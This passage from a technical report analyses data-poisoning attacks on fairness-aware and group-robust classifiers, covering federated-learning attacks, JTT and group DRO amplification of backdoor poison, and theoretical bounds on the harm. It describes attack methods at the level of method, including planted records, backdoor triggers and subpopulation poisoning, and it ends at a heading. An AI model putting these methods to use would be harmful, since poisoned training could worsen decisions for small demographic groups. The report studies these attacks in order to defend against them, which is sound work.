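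The supporting theory concerns naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent once the label is known. For a person in group s, its score for label y is

$$P(Y=y)\,P(S=s\mid Y=y)\prod_i P(X_i=x_i\mid Y=y)$$

and it predicts the label with the higher score. The first two factors multiply to the share of cell (s, y) in the training data. If the features carry no information, the classifier therefore gives everyone in a group the label of that group's larger cell. *Adversarial Bias* proves that enough planted records with random features will make the classifier predict "positive" for every advantaged person and "negative" for every disadvantaged one. The gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds are then both 1.

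An attacker gains here by making a cell *large*, unlike in the attack on a fair learner, which depends on corrupting a small cell. The poisoned cells need not start out small, as shown by the cell sizes calculated from the group sizes and positive rates in the three training sets.

| Cell | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, positive (poisoned) | 93 | 481 | 717 |
| Advantaged, negative | 162 | 272 | 378 |
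| Disadvantaged, positive | 146 | 345 | 2,460 |
| Disadvantaged, negative (poisoned) | 399 | 402 | 2,216 |

(The groups are again men and women. The positive label on COMPAS appears to mean *no* new arrest here, which makes women the advantaged group.)

The attack adds points to the smallest and largest cells in the German data and to the two largest in the drug data. In COMPAS, it adds none to the smallest cell. If the features carried no information, 70 planted positives would give the advantaged German group a positive majority, and 245 planted negatives would give the disadvantaged COMPAS group a negative majority. The drug data would need none, because each group's majority already has the label the attacker wants. The attacker needs the rest of its budget to outweigh the other features.

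The attack is supposed to choose at each step which of the two groups to poison, but the published rule cannot do so. It compares how far

$$\frac{\big|(n_{11}-n_{10})-(n_{01}-n_{00})\big|}{n}$$

would rise under each option, where $n_{sy}$ is the size of cell (s, y) and s = 1 is the advantaged group. Adding k records to $n_{11}$ gives exactly the same result as adding k to $n_{00}$, so the options always tie, and the published algorithm then chooses the disadvantaged group. The code behind the experiments may use another rule. The paper gives no counts of planted records by cell.

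Its main results are for ε = 1, with as many poisoned records as clean ones. Against logistic regression, the attack raised the equalized-odds gap by 0.77 to 0.83 on the three datasets, while the best anchoring attack raised it by 0.37 to 0.67. The difference was greater for decision trees, where the attack raised the gap by 0.73 to 0.78 and no anchoring attack raised it by more than 0.22. The gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

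The attack was meant to leave accuracy mostly intact, but at this budget accuracy fell by 18 to 42 points in eleven of the twelve combinations. Some of these drops are hard to explain. A classifier that sorted the COMPAS records purely by gender would classify about 51% of them correctly, and ordinary models are right about two-thirds of the time on uncleaned COMPAS data, so complete segregation by gender should lower accuracy by roughly 16 points. Three of the four COMPAS models reportedly lost 28 to 42 points.

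### Poison in the form of a model update

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a set of clients, such as banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own records and returns the changed version, and the server averages the results. A malicious client can return any model it chooses. It adds no training records to anyone else's data, so no cell receives poisoned records. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) was an early demonstration that a small number of clients could make the shared model more accurate on some classes than others.

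EAB-FL targets demographic groups. The malicious client first trains normally. It then estimates how each of its records from the advantaged group affects the model's accuracy on the targeted group, and keeps the most harmful ones. It trains further on these records alone, with penalties for moving far from the honest update and for changing neurons that matter for predictions about the advantaged group. The attacker can alter the remaining neurons without losing much overall accuracy.

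Meerza and Liu tested the attack on plain averaging and on four methods designed to be fair. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap before and after the attack, by gender on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and by race on the other two datasets.

| Method | CelebA | Adult | UTK Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.38 |
| Q-FFL | 0.19 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
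| GIFAIR-FL | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.21 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.31 |
| FairFed | 0.16 → 0.31 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 0.17 → 0.28 |
| FedFB | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.19 → 0.32 | 0.16 → 0.30 |

The fair methods ended with smaller gaps than plain averaging in every case, whereas the fair learners in Chang and colleagues' experiment became less fair than ordinary ones. The gaps rose by 0.11 to 0.17 under the fair methods and by 0.14 to 0.18 under plain averaging. Accuracy fell by two to six points under the fair methods and by three under plain averaging. However, only FairFed and FedFB try to equalise treatment between demographic groups, while Q-FFL and GIFAIR-FL try to equalise performance between clients.

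The number of malicious clients these results require is unclear. For CelebA, the results table lists a 10% chance of each client being malicious, but the text reports the same gaps at 30%. When Kasyap and colleagues ran EAB-FL on Adult with one malicious client in ten, the demographic-parity gap under plain averaging stayed at 0.371.

Their own attack is simpler. The malicious client trains to minimise

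$$\ell(w)-\lambda M(w)$$

where w now stands for the model's parameters and M measures unfairness. The minus sign rewards the client for widening the gap. Kasyap and colleagues take M from the constraints in Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method and describe the attack as exploiting fairness constraints. But the constraint, with its sign reversed, is in the attacker's training. The attack also works on plain averaging, which has no constraint to exploit.

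The table gives the demographic-parity gap and accuracy on Adult before the attack and when two of the ten clients are malicious. In the first pair of columns, each client has a random sample of the data. In the second pair, the data are divided by an attribute, so the clients differ.

| Method | Random split: gap | Accuracy (%) | Split by attribute: gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.371 → 0.498 | 70.8 → 71.3 | 0.314 → 0.986 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
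| FairFed | 0.368 → 0.498 | 70.8 → 71.4 | 0.324 → 0.983 | 70.8 → 51.5 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 → 0.084 | 70.8 → 69.7 | 0.045 → 0.085 | 75.3 → 57.8 |

The headline claim that a single malicious client increased bias by up to 90% comes from FairTrade on another census dataset, where the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. Kasyap and colleagues divide the increase by the final gap, so a tenfold rise appears as 90%, even though the final gap is only one percentage point. Almost every accuracy figure in the table is below the 75% that a model would score by always predicting "negative", since three-quarters of people in Adult have that label. The figures may instead be balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on positives and negatives.

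FairFed gave no protection. It adjusts each client's weight according to its fairness score, and when the clients' data are alike it weights them nearly equally. FairTrade kept the gap below 0.1 in both settings. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival defence, calls FairTrade the strongest published baseline against this kind of attack. FairTrade still lost 17.5 points of accuracy when the data were split by attribute, compared with 22.0 for plain averaging.

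FairTrade has each client train under a fairness constraint, yet it did not do worse than plain averaging, so such constraints don't always make learners easier to poison. This is probably because honest clients measure the rates on their own records, which the attacker cannot change. The gap they see is therefore a real one that the malicious clients have put into the shared model, and correcting it makes the model fairer.

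## Do other ways of helping small groups have the same weakness?

A fair learner like the reductions method requires equal rates across groups and enforces them by giving some records more weight. Either the requirement or the weighting could make it vulnerable to poisoning. Two older methods help show which, because one uses weights without checking any rates and the other equalises rates without weighting any training record.

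### Weights without equal rates

Reweighing, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, sets every weight before training begins. Each record in the cell with group a and label y gets the weight

$$W(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data that the cell would hold if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. In the cleaned COMPAS data, the smaller group makes up 39.7% of the records and positives make up 39.0%, so if group and label were unrelated, 15.5% of the records would be positives from the smaller group. The actual share is 7.2%, which gives those records a weight of 2.15. After reweighing, both groups have the same weighted share of positive labels, 39%.

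The weights depend only on the number of records in each cell. The table shows how the weights change if an attacker adds 211 records to the smallest cell, as in the running example with ε = 0.10.

| COMPAS cell | Weight on clean data | Weight after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group, negative | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| Larger group, positive | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Smaller group, negative | 0.75 | 0.85 |
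| Smaller group, positive | 2.15 | 1.29 |

Extra positive examples in the smaller group weaken the link between group and label that reweighing is meant to remove, so all four weights move towards 1. The reductions method reacts the opposite way because, unlike reweighing, it measures the gap and raises its multipliers for as long as the gap remains.

In the crude model used earlier, the planted records look exactly like the smaller group's 686 negatives. After reweighing, the 211 planted records have a combined weight of 272 and the negatives 582, so the learner still does best by misclassifying the planted records. With twice as much poison, the totals are 455 and 641, and the learner's best choice is the same. Chang and colleagues did not attack a reweighed classifier, but this arithmetic suggests that fixed weights alone help an attacker fairly little. The drawback is that reweighing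 does not ensure that the finished classifier treats the groups equally.

### Equal rates without weights

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues leaves training alone and adjusts the finished classifier's predictions. It chooses four probabilities p(a,ŷ), one for each combination of group a and original prediction ŷ. Each is the chance that a person with that group and prediction ends up with a "positive". If the original classifier has true positive rate $T_a$ and false positive rate $F_a$ in group a, the adjusted rates are

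$$T_a\,p(a,1)+(1-T_a)\,p(a,0)\quad\text{and}\quad F_a\,p(a,1)+(1-F_a)\,p(a,0)$$

The method picks the four probabilities that minimise expected errors while making both rates equal across the groups. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Its only inputs are the counts of each combination of group, label and prediction.

In the running example, the measured true positive rates are 0.95 and 0.40. If the classifier also correctly classifies 95% of the negatives in each group, the solution to the program leaves the smaller group's predictions unchanged. In the larger group, it keeps only 42% of the positive predictions and changes 3% of the negative ones to positive, which produces the 370 extra mistakes counted earlier.

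In Chang and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, post-processing had the lowest accuracy of the four classifiers under all six algorithmic attacks, but it also had the lowest accuracy before any attack. The reductions learner with δ = 0.01 lost more points of accuracy than post-processing in four of the six attacks and the same number in one.

Averaging within cells therefore causes the weakness in both methods. The reductions method acts on those averages using weights, and post-processing acts on them by randomly changing predictions.

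### Training for the worst-off group

Equal rates are not the only possible goal. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead tries to make the worst-off group's loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted it to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that many researchers still consider the method the state of the art. A "group" in this literature is usually a combination of an attribute and a label, which this report calls a cell.

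The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it draws a record (x, y) from some group g, raises that group's weight according to the loss on the record, rescales the weights, and then adjusts the model:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The two η's are step sizes. Groups with high losses gain weight exponentially, much as broken constraints do in the reductions method.

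This objective again divides by the cell size, $n_g$. A record in group g counts $q_g/p_g$ times as much as in ordinary training, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data. If all the weight went to the smallest COMPAS cell, each record there would count 13.9 times as much, or 6.4 times after the attacker had added 211 records. Records can count at most this much, far less than the factor of more than 1,100 that the reductions method allows in principle. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a bonus of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, since models overfit small groups more. This shifts even more weight to small groups, and it raised worst-group accuracy on one dataset from 84.6% to 90.5%.

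Unlike a fairness constraint, group DRO does not reward a classifier for closing a false gap by misclassifying the larger group, because its objective does not improve when a better-off group does worse. It can still do harm by trying to fit the poison. Suppose the planted records look like the smaller group's negatives, and the classifier is otherwise perfect and may randomise. Leaving the poison misclassified gives the smallest cell an error rate of 58%. If the classifier instead predicts "positive" for 37% of all records that look like this, the error rate is 37% both in the smallest cell and among the smaller group's negatives, which is the lowest possible error rate for the worst cell. About 250 honest people, or 12% of the clean data, then get the wrong prediction. All of them belong to the smaller group, whereas under the fair learners the larger group lost most.

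### What group DRO does with noisy or tiny groups

Two small simulations support this reasoning, though neither involves an attacker. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups, two with 450 records each and one with 100. They flipped the labels of a random 20% of the first group, which kept its loss higher than the others'. Group DRO then trained only on that noisy group and gave no weight to the clean minority. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, against 0.25 for a rival method that trains on whichever group's updates help all groups most. High loss, rather than small size, attracted the weight. An attacker therefore has to make a group look badly served, which takes the fewest records when the group is small.

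Their other simulation shows how much dividing by group size can increase the weight of each record in a small group. Two groups had 499 records each and the third had two. Each group had a different best rule, and the rule for one large group was halfway between the other two. Group DRO split its weight evenly between the other large group and the two-record group, so two records counted for as much as 499. In ordinary training, they would have had 0.2% of the total weight.

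Fixed group weights might carry less risk than group DRO, but they don't always work as well. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses (those with a single valley, as in logistic regression), the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed set of group weights. Finding those weights, however, requires solving the group DRO problem first, and the equivalence can fail for neural networks. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size came close to group DRO on two image datasets, but on a language dataset its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

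### Finding neglected records without group labels

Group DRO needs to know every training record's group, and collecting that information is often expensive or impossible. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method, JTT, that infers it from mistakes. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the error set E, the training records that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model to minimise a weighted loss,

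$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is a chosen factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for records in E and 1 for all others. The idea is that a model trained briefly learns the pattern that fits most of the data, and its mistakes fall mainly on groups for which the pattern fails.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four datasets. Waterbirds has photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and waterbirds on land are rare. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI the task is to classify how two sentences relate logically, and in CivilComments it is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy on the worst-off group and that group's share of the data and of the error set.

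| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The last column shows that between 81% and 98% of the records it up-weighted came from outside the worst-off group. JTT works as a rough way of weighting cells, and which individual records it picks seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced every record in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

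An ordinary model does best by getting the poison wrong, which is why ERM can ignore the poison and also why it ends up in the error set. In the running COMPAS example, the error set would contain the 211 planted records and about 106 honest ones, so two-thirds of it would be poison. If the planted records look like the smaller group's negatives, up-weighting by a factor of 4 would be enough to make the second model predict "positive" for all of them. Published JTT settings include factors of 50 and 100.

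One check on this is the validation set, a separate sample that does have group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the factor by measuring worst-group accuracy on that set, and a clean one would expose a factor that ruined predictions for a whole group. Without those labels, JTT mostly stops working anyway. Tuning for average accuracy instead cut its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%. Delzer and Bender found that tuning becomes unreliable when minority records are scarce in the validation set too.

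### When the hardest records are mistakes

Mislabelled records cause similar trouble without any attacker. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied two methods that also work without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted share of the training data, such as the worst 20%. χ²-DRO shifts weight towards high-loss records more gradually. Group DRO, a different method, gives a single odd record less influence because it averages over whole groups.

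On 5,049 COMPAS training records, both DRO methods did worse than ERM, on average and for the worst-off of four overlapping groups (white, other, male and female). Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under an ordinary model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM did slightly worse and both DRO methods did much worse.

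Their remedy, DORO, ranks the records in each training batch by loss, discards a fixed share with the highest loss, and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest. This improved both methods on the original COMPAS data. The user has to guess the share, which should be at least as large as the true share of bad records. Guessing too high is risky when the neglected group is tiny. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of their dataset, so discarding the hardest 2% could remove the records the method is meant to help.

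*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports the same problem in JTT. On artificial data with random label errors, JTT up-weighted mainly the mislabelled records, and the second model memorised them. With label noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, JTT and CVaR DRO both had much lower worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method. That method may up-weight only sets of records that a simple function of the features can pick out, such as "waterbirds on land". Random label errors do not form such a set, but poison might, because an attacker who puts all the poisoned records in one cell has created a group that is easy to describe. The paper's theory section acknowledges that the method could memorise bad records if a simple function can separate them.

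### Poison that a group-robust method amplifies

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate attacks in *Like Oil and Water*. They used two methods, JTT and GEORGE. GEORGE clusters the records in each class by how an ordinary model represents them internally, then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. The models were ResNet-18s, a standard type of image classifier, and each result is an average of three runs.

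The experiments used three attacks. The backdoor attack adds images with a small white square in the corner and a wrong label, which are meant to make the model misclassify any image with the square. The subpopulation attack adds mislabelled records resembling one group, to lower accuracy on that group. Gradient matching slightly changes correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies a few images chosen in advance. Poison made up 2% of the training set for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the others.

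To isolate the effect of the extra weight, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran a version with the poison removed by hand from the up-weighted set but left in the training data. The last two columns compare the attacks' success rates.

| Method, dataset and attack | Poison up-weighted | Smallest group up-weighted | Success, poison not amplified | Success, method as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
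| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.8% | 31.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 100% | 96.2% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 15.8% |

The methods identified the poison slightly more reliably than the minority they were meant to find, and up-weighted at most 12.5% of records from the largest groups. Four of the five attacks failed almost completely without the extra weight. The gradient matching result is weak evidence because that attack had only five target images, so a difference of 6.7 points over three runs amounts to one image in one run.

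A separate test compared JTT directly with ERM, as Chang and colleagues did for fairness constraints. It used the subpopulation attack on CelebA and measured the attack's success by the relative drop in accuracy on the targeted group.

| Poison in training set | Attack success: ERM | Attack success: JTT | Worst-group accuracy: ERM | Worst-group accuracy: JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% |
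| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

ERM was unaffected by the poison at every level, as were the unconstrained COMPAS models. JTT was still far better than ERM for the worst-off group with up to 1% poison, but it had lost nearly all of that advantage at 2%. The backdoor attacks are harder to notice, because worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at about 79% whether or not JTT amplified the poison. A validation set would not reveal the attack unless it contained images with the white square.

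More weight did not always make the attack stronger. On Waterbirds, the backdoor succeeded 66.6% of the time with an up-weighting factor of 20, 28.8% with a factor of 50, and 20.4% with the usual 100. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The results also varied a lot between runs.

### Can a loss threshold tell poison from a minority?

They also offer a proof that, under certain conditions, it cannot. Consider records from the group that the first model finds easiest, and suppose that it gives their true label an average probability of 0.97. If an attacker flips the labels of such records, the model gives the new labels a probability of only 0.03. A neglected minority might get 0.30, so its loss is lower than the poison's. The theorem states that if both probabilities have the same standard deviation σ, and

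$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

then a random minority record has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability above 1 − ϵ. Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the average probabilities for the minority and the poison, and ϵ is a chosen error level, not the contamination ratio. For 0.30 and 0.03 and an error level of 10%, σ can be at most about 0.03, which is a strict requirement.

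An experiment on CelebA is consistent with this reasoning. Backdoor poison made from images of the three larger groups succeeded 91% to 98% of the time, while poison made from images of blond men, the hardest group, succeeded 0.1% of the time.

The impossibility theorem rules out only methods that up-weight everything above a single loss threshold, since they cannot reach the minority without including the poison. The proof places a line halfway between the average losses of the minority and the poison, with most of the poison above it and most of the minority below. In the same idealised setting, a method that ignored losses above that line would separate them well, and DORO attempts roughly this. The adversarial sampling attack of Chang and colleagues is harder to counter because its planted records are genuine, correctly labelled members of the smallest cell, so no loss threshold can separate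 them from unusual honest members.

### Defences that remove the minority

Many defences against poisoning look for outliers and delete them. In the second half of *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested one called EPIc, which repeatedly removes training records whose gradients are unlike those of other records. EPIc eventually removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed most of the smallest group at about the same pace. It removed far fewer records from the large groups.

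With a backdoor attack on a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% for normal EPIc and 54.8% for a version prevented from deleting any minority record. Overall accuracy was about 94% for both, so that figure alone would not have shown the difference. On Waterbirds the differences were 3 to 7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

The effect also shrank as the dataset grew, from 9.2 points with 20% of CelebA to 3.9 with 50% and 2.3 with all of it. This was mainly because the protected version did worse on more data, and normal EPIc never got above 47%. These experiments clearly show that EPIc deletes minority records, but how much this lowers accuracy is less certain.

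Defences for federated learning had larger effects. Taking the median of the clients' updates instead of the average lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points but left overall accuracy unchanged. Two stricter defences lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points and overall accuracy by 11 to 19, although some of these figures varied by more than 20 points between runs.

An obvious compromise is to run both kinds of method and stop JTT from up-weighting anything that EPIc flags. On Waterbirds this did not work well. Getting the backdoor's success rate below 1% cost more than 35 points of worst-group accuracy. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues gave JTT a perfect list of the poison instead, it kept worst-group accuracy above 80% with the attack below 1%. The two goals are therefore compatible in principle. What is missing is a way to recognise the poison, and a high loss or an unusual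 gradient does not provide one. (Some newer versions of group DRO come with proofs of robustness to corrupted data.)

### Do weights still matter in very large networks?

Everything so far assumes that the model cannot fit all its training data, so it fits some records at the expense of others. Large neural networks often can fit everything, including mislabelled records. If the loss on every record is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 10 or 100 changes almost nothing. Multiplying losses in this way is called importance weighting, and Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which it had little effect on neural networks unless something restrained the training.

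Their own results show the same for group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and group DRO. The "strong penalty" discourages large parameter values, and early stopping ends training before the network has memorised the data.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits everything | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
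| With a strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| With early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until the network could no longer memorise the training records. Waterbirds is a partial exception, with a gain of 17 points even when both models fit every training record. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* mentions another remedy, discarding records from large groups instead of up-weighting small ones, since a network cannot memorise records it isn't trained on.

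The same argument applies to fairness constraints. A network that classifies every training record correctly, including the planted ones, has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every cell. Its fairness gap on the training data is zero, so the multipliers stay at zero and no record gains weight. The constraint then gives the attacker no extra influence, but it doesn't help small groups either. The network has still memorised the poison and may make mistakes on new people who resemble it. Post-processing would work again if it measured the rates on data the network had not seen, but an attacker would then have reason to poison that data instead.

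In practice, developers have to regularize the network for group DRO or JTT to work, so the JTT experiments in *Like Oil and Water* used a strong penalty. Regularization restores the attacker's leverage as well as the methods' benefit. A larger network was no safer under that penalty. The Waterbirds backdoor succeeded 70.6% of the time against ResNet-50, compared with 20.4% against the smaller ResNet-18.

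## What damage is unavoidable in theory?

The experiments test particular attacks on particular learners, so a better training method might withstand those attacks. Theorists instead ask how much harm an adversary can do no matter which learner is used. Most of their results use the malicious noise model, in which the adversary can replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the training records with anything it likes.

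Without a fairness constraint, the answer has been known since Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the model in 1988. As Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, states it, an adversary can force any learner that makes fixed predictions to an error rate of about

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

even when a perfect classifier exists, and plain ERM does no worse than this. The fraction is the same number as the contamination ratio ε, so 100 planted records per 1,000 clean ones can cost up to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

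A simple example shows why. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people have identical features and the same label, and the adversary adds 100 copies with the opposite label. The training data now contains 100 positives and 100 negatives with identical features. If the learner predicts the wrong label for them, it misclassifies a tenth of the population. The unconstrained COMPAS model lost 6.1 points at ε = 0.10, which is within this limit, but the two strictest fair learners exceeded it.

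### Two populations that look the same

Konstantinov and Lampert asked what the same adversary can do to fairness. Their first theorem concerns demographic parity. Let P be the smaller group's share of the population. For some learning problems, whatever method the learner uses, the adversary has at least an even chance of causing both

$$\text{excess error}\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2P(1-P)\Big\}$$

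and

$$\text{excess fairness gap}\ \ge\ \min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P(1-P)(1-\alpha)},\ 1\Big\}$$

"Excess" is relative to the best classifier available to the learner, and both quantities describe real people, not the poisoned data. For small α, the second bound is of order α/P. It applies to methods that reweight the data, constrain training or correct the finished classifier, and collecting more data does not lower it.

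The proof uses two populations that require different classifiers but produce the same poisoned data. The table gives an example with ε = 0.10 and a smaller group that makes up 20% of the population. The example has four types of people, and people of the same type have the same features.

| Type | Group | Label | Population I | Population II | Either one after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
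| 1 | Larger | Positive | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2 | Smaller | Negative | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | Smaller | Positive | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | Larger | Negative | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | Larger | Negative | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | Smaller | Positive | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The learner must choose between two classifiers. Both accept type 1 and reject type 2. Classifier A also accepts type 3 and rejects type 4, and classifier B does the reverse. In Population I, A classifies everyone correctly and B misclassifies 100 people. A accepts 25% of the smaller group and 94% of the larger, a gap of 0.69. B accepts nobody from the smaller group and everybody from the larger, a gap of 1. In Population II, the results for A and B are swapped.

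The adversary adds to each population the 100 records that occur only in the other one. Both populations then produce the same data, shown in the last column, so the learner cannot tell which population its data came from. More records would only make its estimates of the proportions in that column more precise. Any rule it follows will pick the wrong classifier at least half the time in at least one of the two populations. The wrong choice lowers accuracy by 10 points and widens the gap by 0.31.

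The gap grows by more than the error because the error is a fraction of the whole population, while each acceptance rate is a fraction of one group. The wrong classifier changes the decision for 100 people, or 10% of the population. Fifty of them are in the smaller group, where they shift the acceptance rate by 50/200, or 0.25. The other 50 shift the larger group's rate by 50/800, or about 0.06.

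A classifier that could see each person's group would escape this trap, because people of types 3 and 4 are positive exactly when they belong to the smaller group. But putting both doubtful types in the smaller group creates a similar trap for classifiers that do see group membership.

### The bound for equal opportunity

In the demographic-parity example, even the better classifier has a large gap. The corresponding proof for equal opportunity adds a fifth type of person, and in each population one of the two classifiers is then perfectly accurate and perfectly fair. The adversary is responsible for the whole gap, which can be as large as

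$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)P}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2P}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where P is now the share of the smaller cell of positives. (A further cap applies if negatives are rarer than that cell, which is not so in COMPAS or Adult.) The table gives the bound for a problem with the same cell sizes as three familiar datasets.

| Smaller cell of positives | P | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 9.1% (ε = 0.10) | α = 16.7% (ε = 0.20) |
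|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high-earning women | 2.6% | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COMPAS after cleaning | 7.2% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1 |
| COMPAS before cleaning | about 16% | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 is larger than 0.58, the most that the same poison can move any one classifier's measured rate in that cell, because the poison moves two classifiers' rates towards each other. Among 1,000 clean records, the cell has 72 people, 50 of them of one doubtful type. The right classifier accepts all 72, and the wrong one accepts only the other 22, a true positive rate of 0.31. The adversary then adds 50 positives of the other doubtful type, which only the wrong classifier accepts. Each classifier now accepts 72 of 122, so both have a measured rate of 0.59, although their real rates differ by 0.69.

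The trap works only because the learner has so few classifiers to choose from. A classifier that accepted both doubtful types would have a true positive rate of 1 for both groups in either population, and would misclassify only 5% of people. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that a learner can always be perfectly fair if it can choose a constant classifier, which gives everybody the same prediction. Their theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every family of classifiers, but they don't show that every family has the problem. Logistic regression, for example, includes constant classifiers.

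The bounds are also close to the worst that can happen. Take a learner that minimises its error on the poisoned data plus λ times the fairness gap measured there. With enough data, its true score on the same combination exceeds the best possible by at most

$$3\alpha+\lambda\,\frac{4\alpha}{P/3+\alpha}$$

which is again of order α plus λα/P. This learner has no defence against poisoning at all. So a defence that relies on the same single dataset can improve the worst case by a constant factor at most. In practice that factor could matter a great deal, because the fraction multiplying λ is twice their already loose bound on shifts in measured rates.

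A second method treats accuracy and fairness separately. It lists the classifiers that are nearly the most accurate on the poisoned data, lists those that are nearly the fairest, and picks any classifier on both lists. If some classifier is both the most accurate and the fairest on the true distribution, the excess error is at most 6α in the limit of large data, and the excess gap is again of order α/P. The learner needs α and P to decide what counts as "nearly". Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them by having a trusted authority check a small random sample of the records.

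### Unfairness that leaves accuracy unchanged

An adversary can also widen the gap without reducing accuracy. This happens in the first example if the labels are changed so that types 3 and 4 are both positive. In Population I, type 3 belongs to the smaller group and type 4 to the larger, and in Population II these are reversed. The learner still has the same two classifiers, and each wrongly rejects 50 people in either population. Both are 95% accurate, but one has a gap of 0.69 and the other a gap of 1.

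The adversary adds records of both types with the groups swapped, which again makes the populations indistinguishable. The features and labels of these records are plausible, and only the recorded group is false. The possible harm to demographic parity is as large as in the first theorem.

For equal opportunity, the proof gives a slightly weaker bound, equal to the earlier one multiplied by 1 − P/P′, where P′ is the share of the larger group's positives. Konstantinov and Lampert believe this factor comes from their method of proof, not from the problem itself. With the cell sizes of the cleaned COMPAS data, the factor is 0.77, and the gap could still grow by 0.54 at ε = 0.10.

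Tests of overall accuracy would miss this harm even on clean data. Many systems also do not record group membership when they make predictions, often for privacy reasons, so they lack the information needed to compare groups.

### What random predictions can repair

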